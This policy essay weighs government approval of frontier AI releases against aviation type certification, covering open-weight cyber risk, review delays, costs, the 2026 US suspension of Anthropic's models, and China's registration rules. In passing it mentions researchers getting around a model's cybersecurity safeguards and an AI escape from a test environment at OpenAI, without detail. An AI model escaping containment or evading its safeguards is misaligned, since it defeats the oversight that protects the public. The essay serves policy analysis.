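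They found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. In 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A regulator with a veto would have had to decide within days whether these results were acceptable for a model whose weights it could never recall.

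The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release exempts open-weight models. Mitchell reported that on 4 August 2026 officials told AI companies they were considering including open-weight models. For now, the framework leaves out the releases that are hardest to reverse. The exemption could be defended on the grounds that open models trail closed ones, so officials will usually have already examined a stronger model. But that earlier review may have relied on filters that an open model's users can remove.

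### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available as a service in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as that training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept general programming tasks.

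Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so the removals took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Someone with the weights could also train the model on security material again, so a regulator would want the score after such training.

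Moonshot's stated principle is that its open weights should not advance the frontier of cyberattack ability. It justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by pointing out that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

If the pass mark is a comparison with existing models, the regulator has a baseline even when nobody can agree on an absolute level of safety. But a closed model is less dangerous than an open one with the same ability if its developer filters requests and bans attackers. The standard could also slip if developers compared their models with the most dangerous one already available. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so one company could use another's reckless release to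 justify its own.

### Whether a national gate moves the risk abroad

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

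The gap in cyberattack ability seems to be longer. In October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were available, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK institute had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. These comparisons use publicly available models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so the developers' full lead is probably longer.

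Critics of a national gate can use these figures to argue that it would only move the risk abroad. If American regulators refused a model, a foreign developer could publish a similar one within months, and Americans would be exposed to it anyway. A slow review could have a similar effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Fable 5.1, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. If a regulator had held back Fable 5.1 for those 64 days, and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the public could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service first. Fable 5.1 would have come out on the same day as Kimi's weights, which nobody could recall once they were published.

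Moonshot might not have kept to its schedule, though. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused it of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If foreign developers learn partly from released American models, delaying those models would delay the foreign ones too. The accusation doesn't cover K3.1 Pro, a later model, and nobody outside Moonshot can say how much that model depended on anyone else's releases.

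Supporters of a gate can also reply that a large market gives a regulator influence over foreign companies. A foreign aircraft manufacturer submits its designs to the FAA because it wants to sell to American airlines. A government could similarly forbid companies to sell or host unapproved models from any country. Moonshot sells access to its models as well as publishing them, so it could lose sales under such a rule.

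That influence could reach some users of open weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so many users would rent access from a hosting company. A regulator could order hosts in its own country to stop offering the model. This would work better against businesses and casual misuse than against a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware. It would become less effective as developers produced smaller models with the same abilities.

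### Accepting another country's findings

If many countries used market access this way, a developer might have to pass a separate review in each. Aviation authorities reduce this duplication through bilateral agreements that let one country rely on part of another's work. An imported airliner is entitled to a US airworthiness certificate if its design has a US type certificate, the country of manufacture certifies that the individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly, and the FAA agrees. The FAA can also use the exporting country's tests when deciding whether to issue the type certificate, instead of repeating them all.

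These agreements don't oblige a country to accept every judgement its partner makes. In March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. Recognition depends on each authority continuing to believe that the other is competent and independent.

Governments have little of this in place for AI. They share no list of requirements for frontier models, and most have no agency that could judge the evidence. A government would hesitate to share classified tests for biological and nuclear risks, even with an ally. Developers might also refuse to give a foreign state access to their weights. China has its own release rules, but American officials would be unlikely to accept a Chinese finding that a model was safe, and Chinese officials might be just as wary of an American one.

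Britain and the United States could start more modestly by building on their joint test of Kimi K3. They used the same tasks and published a single set of results, which either could have relied on if it had been deciding whether to approve the model. They could formally agree to accept each other's cyber tests while each keeping control over its own final decision. This would spare developers some repeated work, but it would do less about models from countries outside the agreement, such as Kimi K3.

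## Delay, cost and new entrants

Agreements between countries could spare a developer from repeated reviews of the same model, but even one review takes time. Leading developers now release a new top model every two or three months, and opponents of approval doubt that any regulator could keep up.

### Review periods and release dates

According to the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump's June 2026 order gives the government up to 30 days with a model if the developer volunteers it. A draft he rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The table compares these periods with how long several models were the newest in their line.

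| Model | Released | Days until the next one | 14 days as a share | 30 days as a share | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 84 (GPT-5.4) | 17% | 36% | Longer than the interval |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 49 (GPT-5.5) | 29% | 61% | Longer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 (Opus 4.7) | 20% | 43% | Longer |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 (Opus 4.8) | 33% | 71% | Longer |
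| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 (Fable 5.1) | 17% | 36% | Longer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 69 (Fable 5.2) | 20% | 43% | Longer |

An application to certify an airliner stays valid for five years. A developer releasing models at the pace of the Fable series would release about two dozen in that time. The Fable dates come from Nolan (2026), who covered the first launch for Fortune, from Amazon's cloud business AWS (2026), and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

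Developers keep selling older models after they release new ones, so a model's life is longer than the table suggests. Anthropic still offered Opus 4.6 after releasing Opus 4.8. But a new model is worth most while it is the best available, so the intervals in the table are a fair measure of the time a developer fears losing.

Suppose a developer plans to replace a model after 150 days. If the successor arrives on its original date, a 30-day review takes up 20 percent of the first model's time as the newest, and a 90-day review takes up 60 percent. If the successor has to wait for a review of the same length, the first model still gets its full 150 days, only later. Customers then get every model 30 or 90 days late, which is a real loss but a smaller one than giving up most of every model's life. The larger loss occurs when the successor comes from a rival that does not need approval.

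Delays get longer if the regulator can review only one of a developer's models at a time. If each Fable model had needed a 90-day review that could not start until Anthropic was ready to release the model, Fable 5 would have come out on 7 September, after a 90-day delay. Fable 5.1 would have had to wait for that review to finish and then for its own, so it would have come out on 6 December, after 96 days. Fable 5.2 would have come out on 6 March 2027, after 117 days. With enough staff to review two models at once, the regulator would have kept every delay to 90 days.

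### Starting the review during training

Much of a review can be done before the model is finished. *Certified Safe* proposes that officials agree the requirements, prepare private tests, inspect security and test early checkpoints while training continues. If two thirds of the work happens then, a 90-day review adds only 30 days at the end, and a model replaced after five months loses 20 percent of its time on the market instead of 60. A 30-day review adds 10 days, or about 7 percent. The developer also needs some time for its own final tests, so if officials work alongside its staff, the review delays release only by the days it runs beyond those tests.

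The last third is hard to shorten because developers often finish the safeguards late, and reinforcement learning can change a model's abilities after most of the checkpoints. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Reviewers may therefore need more time with each finished model while developers give them less.

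The recent METR study of Anthropic gives an idea of how long a careful assessment takes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 during the study and Fable 5.2 eleven days after it ended. The study examined the whole company, so it did not delay either model. A regulator could save a lot of time before each launch by doing its slowest work at the company level.

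### What faster progress does to the argument

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that growth on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

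Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when the researchers included other developers' models. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. It is less clear how far these findings apply to messier work outside the tests.

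If models improve twice as fast, a customer who waits 30 days falls as far behind as one who waited 60 days at the old pace. Even if they improve only 1.4 times as fast, a 30-day wait is equivalent to 42 days at the old pace.

It also makes skipping the review more dangerous. A successor that arrives after 75 days may be as large an advance as one that used to take 150, so good results from the previous model are weaker evidence about the new one, and hospitals and software companies have less time to prepare for what it can do. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei himself asked the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anyone who agrees with him would count some delay as a benefit. But a review at release would do little to slow the research, because the company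 could keep using the model internally.

Regulators would also struggle to plan for this pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate on Anthropic's index from about 1.7 to 1.9. An agency that hired staff based on public models would probably hire too few. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Four days later, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

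### Delaying useful models

A review can delay improvements that would make people safer. Two weeks after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mozilla announced that it had used the model to find and patch 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. If access outside Anthropic had been delayed by 30 days, those repairs would have come in May, and a 90-day delay would have pushed them to July.

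New versions can also be safer than the ones they replace. AWS advertised Fable 5.1 as giving fewer confident wrong answers than Fable 5. A seller's description is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, each week of review would have left customers with the less reliable model. Delay can also slow scientific work. Anthropic says that before the release, testers used Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, to solve two open problems in black hole physics.

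The best remedy is to let trusted defenders use a model while the review continues. Anthropic did something like this when it offered Mythos Preview to selected partners 63 days before it put Fable 5, the first public model of that class, on general sale. The June order instead gives the government its 30 days before trusted partners get access, and a wait at that stage does the most harm to defence. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise customers to prepare for delays, though the order also aims to get such models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

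Early access creates a risk that unauthorized people will also get in. A few people in a private Discord channel reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A regulator that gave defenders early access would have to check the access controls first, but this would take less time than evaluating the whole model.

### How many reviews, and how many reviewers

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers that it thinks used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. It estimates that only two used more than 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the totals are now higher.

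These counts are rough because developers often keep their compute figures secret. When Epoch AI checked its method of inferring compute from test scores against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. About a third of the listed models are within that factor of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so a regulator would need the developers' own records to tell which models exceed it. The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is also rough, ranging from 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

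There could be more reviews than models. Epoch AI does not count separate releases built on the same base, but a regulator might have to review each one.

The METR study allows a crude estimate of the staff needed. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, and covered only one category of risk. If each of the four categories in Anthropic's framework took as much work, one model would need 110 person-weeks. The 40 or so new models forecast for 2027 would need 4,400 person-weeks, or nearly 100 people working 46 weeks a year.

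The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, though they also do research. CAISI's budget of $15 million would pay for 30 specialists at an assumed $500,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for computing. An American regulator with that budget would therefore fall behind quickly, although no single country would have to review all 40 models, and later versions of an approved model should take less work. Even with more money, a regulator would struggle to hire enough people with the right skills while frontier developers are competing for them.

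### Compliance costs

No government has run aviation-style approval for a frontier model, so any figure for the cost of compliance is still a guess. At the same assumed salary, 110 weeks of specialist work costs about $1.2 million. The developer would also have to prepare the evidence, answer questions and fix what the reviewers found, which might bring the total to $5 million. A laboratory trial with hundreds of volunteers would add to that. Large developers already do much of this testing, so the extra cost to them would be lower.

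Training still costs more than compliance would. Epoch AI quotes Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, a $5 million compliance bill would add about 17 percent to the training cost. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research and development, the same bill would equal 0.5 percent of that budget per model.

For a new company, the delay could cost more than the paperwork. Suppose a start-up spends $8 million a month and has nothing to sell until its first model gets approval. A 90-day review would cost it $24 million, nearly as much as it spent training the model. An established rival in the same queue would keep earning money from its previous model. A regulator that wanted to protect competition would therefore do more good by reviewing first-time applicants quickly than by cutting their fees.

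### Who would be covered

A threshold based only on compute would cover some young companies. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list include the start-ups Inflection and Mistral, as well as Google, Meta and Huawei. Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and research spending would exempt start-ups like these until they were much larger. ARI's version, with its higher compute limit, would exempt many more developers.

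These exemptions address most of the complaint that approval would shut out newcomers. But a company's obligations would jump suddenly when it grew past the threshold, and it might sell itself to a larger company instead. A transition period would help, for example by applying the rules only to models the company starts training after it crosses the threshold.

The exemptions get harder to defend as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a rate at which the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, the cost of matching a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall as follows, assuming that compliance still costs $5 million and hardware gets no cheaper.

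| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for the same ability | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training cost | $30 million | $10.6 million | $3.8 million |
| Compliance as a share of training cost | 17% | 47% | 133% |

After about 15 months, a new model with this ability would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. If the regulator left the threshold unchanged, newcomers could build such models freely, even if the models had dangerous abilities. If it lowered the threshold to keep covering them, compliance would soon cost more than training, which would seriously burden small companies.

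Anthropic suggests a capability threshold for later, but even with one, the company's financial criteria would exempt a small developer with a very dangerous model. The regulator would need the power to override the exemption for the few models that showed a dangerous ability.

A regulator could identify the models that need a full review with a cheap automated test, required of every developer above a low compute threshold. The test would find nothing worrying in most models, and those would need no further review. Aviation offers a way to reduce the cost of reviewing the rest. An aircraft manufacturer can sometimes show compliance by arguing that its design is similar to one the FAA has already approved. In the same way, a new AI developer whose model was no better at the dangerous tasks than an approved one could rely on the existing findings about how much harm that level of ability can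 do. It would still have to test its own safeguards, because an equally capable model with weaker filters could give attackers more help.

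## What government control of releases has looked like so far

In 2026 the US government forced one AI company to take its newest models offline and got another to delay a launch, although Congress had passed no law requiring approval. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to go through a security assessment.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials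 to choose those partners.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order did not define a covered frontier model and relied on existing budgets. It also warned that the review could miss risks if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short. The tests cover only cyberattacks, one of the four risk categories in Anthropic's framework.

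### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. US officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company said the officials had also approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

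Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick issued the order after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

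Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs an export licence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asked whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Export-control experts told the Miami Herald that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how most people use these models.

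The administration's reason was national security. The letter did not explain why these models needed restrictions, but it cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Later that month, Jacob Helberg of the State Department described a "very careful, deliberate approach to managing the release of our most advanced models" and said the aim was to protect America's friends and partners from attack (The National, 2026).

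Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. They had learned of a possible weakness in a model built on one of the most capable hacking systems in the world, and they could not be sure how far the weakness went. Anthropic ran the model as a service, so the company could restore access if the alarm turned out to be false.

Anthropic disputed the need for this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do what the report described. It also said that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That seems right, since the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

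On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company repeated the researchers' work on other models and found that several weaker ones could produce the same results.

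Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- to tell them quickly about significant weaknesses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Nobody has published a test for alignment with a country's interests, so another developer could not tell from Lutnick's statement how to avoid the same treatment.

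### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but that day it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. In an announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the company said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad release.

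OpenAI described this as a request, and no public order required it to agree. But the Commerce Department had shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier, and the Center for American Progress regards that shutdown as an implicit threat to every other developer. Nobody can prove that OpenAI would have refused without it, but the case shows that a government can delay a release without making a decision that anyone could challenge in court.

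### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. British officials tested Fable 5 before its release, and a ban on sharing would prevent them from doing the same with other American models.

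On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but not the standards or the structure of the process. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The exemption for open-weight models would reduce that disadvantage, but small developers can't confirm that they are exempt without seeing the rules.

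Later that month, Trump signed a separate accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The six companies agreed to monitor what their models can do, work to keep them from hacking other systems, have independent auditors assess them, and let an independent board committee review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but he announced no means of enforcing it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

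According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews.

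The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Each company will also hire its own auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in the Gujarat pollution trial. Under the accord, neither the auditors nor the task force can stop a release, so the government's strongest tool is still the export-control power it used in June.

### How this differs from type certification

| Feature | Type certification | US control of AI releases in 2026 |
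|---|---|---|
| Published requirements | Standing rules, with special conditions usually open to public comment | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
| Known evidence | The manufacturer and the FAA agree on the tests in advance | Anthropic at first received only verbal evidence |
| Reasons given | The FAA must tell a certificate holder why it is acting | The 12 June letter gave no specific reason |
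| Equal treatment | The same standards apply to every airplane in a category | A directive to one company and a request to another |
| Appeal | To an independent board, then to a court | Very limited for export controls, and none for an informal request |

Aviation regulators also act quickly on incomplete evidence. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 before investigators had finished examining the second crash. But it published its order, which cited satellite data and crash-site evidence suggesting a link with the first accident. Lutnick could have given a similar explanation without revealing how to get around the safeguards. Urgency may justify acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to guess what the government was worried about.

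Testing a model, letting it go on sale and then restricting it is also consistent with aviation practice, since the FAA can do the same to an aircraft with an airworthiness directive. The difference is that the FAA has a known standard for deciding what is unsafe.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have started drafting a standard for rating weaknesses in safeguards. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would score each weakness on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. This resembles the way the FAA tolerates minor failures more often than catastrophic ones. By Anthropic's account, the weakness in Fable 5 would score low on the first criterion. But the companies writing the scale also sell the models, so a regulator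 would need to check it before relying on it.

The claim of unequal treatment is harder to judge. The government did not restrict the other models that could produce the same results, but it may have feared that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards would lead to a larger one that exposed a more capable model. Anthropic had also been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the directive, but the government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

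The difference is clearer in the appeal process. A company that loses an aircraft certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. In an emergency, the FAA's order takes effect at once, but the board must decide within 60 days. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, though a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

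### Objections from left and right

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that no legislature approved. It says the decision on Fable 5 may have been legitimate, but it is more concerned about how a president could use the same power in future. Officials might name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. They might hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. They could also secretly require changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release.

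These scenarios are hypothetical, but the think tank points out that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI" and tried to punish critics for their speech. The think tank wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

Scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute have long opposed making companies ask for permission before they offer a new technology, and have warned that AI regulation can become a way to control speech. From that position, the Center for American Progress's safeguards would improve a power that Congress should not create. The safeguards would add paperwork, but a president could still favour a friendly company.

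Both sides agree that the secrecy should end. The signatories of ARI's letter include the Center for American Progress and two free-market groups, the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. Civil-liberties lawyers also object. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

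### Whether model weights are speech

American courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they publish. If a model's weights count as speech, that suspicion could extend to a rule requiring developers to get approval before publishing them.

The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to share an encryption program he had written. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission, which it refused for both the source code and a paper describing the program, according to Lawfare. A federal district court held that both were speech. The argument for treating model weights as speech is weaker, because programmers write source code for other people to read, whereas people can understand little by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

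Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a legislature may restrict weights because of what they do, as long as it doesn't target what they express. Another Lawfare article counters that language models are models of expression and have a good claim to be "pure speech". If that is right, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and was no broader than necessary. Preventing biological attacks would surely be a compelling interest, but officials would have to defend each refusal to allow a release with evidence about the particular model.

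Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In 1965, the Supreme Court set out what such protections require in a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court ruled that the board had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film was not legally protected.

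Those rules put the burden of proof on the government, while aviation law puts it on the manufacturer. If courts applied those rules to model weights, an American regulator could not block an open model's release merely because its developer had failed to prove it safe. Anthropic's framework, under which an agency might have to sue before it could block a release, would fit the 1965 decision much better than aviation-style certification would. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

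The developer of Fable 5 sells access to it without publishing the weights. A regulator might therefore have more freedom to delay a service like this than to stop a developer from publishing weights, even though publication is harder to reverse.

### Two readings of the episode

Officials took three days to withdraw a model that their colleagues had helped test, and they did so under a law that Congress had not written with chatbots in mind. Opponents of approval could argue from these events that an approval statute would create another power that officials could use in ways Congress did not intend.

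A statute might also do little about informal pressure. A developer that will need approval for its next model has a strong reason to agree when an official asks for a favour. Carpenter and Ezell count this dependence among the strengths of drug regulation, but it could also encourage an AI company to accept a political demand that no law supports. Courts may not offer much protection either. *The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026) predicts that officials will work around, override or ignore rulings on AI that seem unacceptable enough.

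Supporters of approval can answer with Sexton's point that the government could already stop a model without an approval law. On this reading, the problem was that the procedure lacked a published standard, a stated reason and somebody independent to appeal to. Anthropic drew the same conclusion on the night it lost its two newest models, when it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

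The second reading fits the suspension of Fable 5 better, because type certification has an established remedy for each of the main complaints, while the first better fits the delay of GPT-5.6, because a company that has agreed to wait has little use for an appeal. A statute could reduce the problem by requiring officials to publish every request to delay a model and barring them from using export controls to restrict an approved model without new evidence.

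Both readings are based on a few months under one administration. Another government might have used the same powers more carefully, but a law on releases has to work under presidents its drafters don't trust.

### China's registration system

China already has a written approval procedure, which shows that written rules alone do not keep politics out. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China but not to models that companies or researchers use only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

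The provider usually files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. A company that builds its product on a model somebody else has registered can follow a simpler local procedure.

A technical document from February 2024 sets out what providers have to test. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. For each assessment, the provider draws on banks of test questions:

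| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers covering all the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

A model tested on the smallest permitted samples could give 100 unacceptable answers in the first test and still pass. It could also answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse up to 15 of those it should answer. The provider must also check samples of its training data by hand. Officials may ask the model their own questions before deciding, so passing the published tests does not guarantee registration. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept much the same approach.

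The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It can handle so many partly because the tests are short and the providers run most of them. These numbers are poor evidence that a government could examine hundreds of models for dangerous abilities, which would take far more work.

China's pass marks are specific and developers can read them, whereas the US government's tests are classified. But China's process mainly covers what chatbots tell the public, especially about politics. It offers much less protection against models that help with cyberattacks or resist human control. It also excludes companies' internal use of models, so it would miss an escape from a test environment like the one at OpenAI in July.

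Publishing the rules makes a regulator more predictable without limiting what it may demand. A Chinese provider knows roughly how often its model must refuse to discuss certain subjects, but it still has to comply. An American approval law could limit a regulator's demands by naming the dangers it may consider, such as biological weapons, and forbidding it to set conditions on political content. A developer could then ask a court to strike out any such condition.
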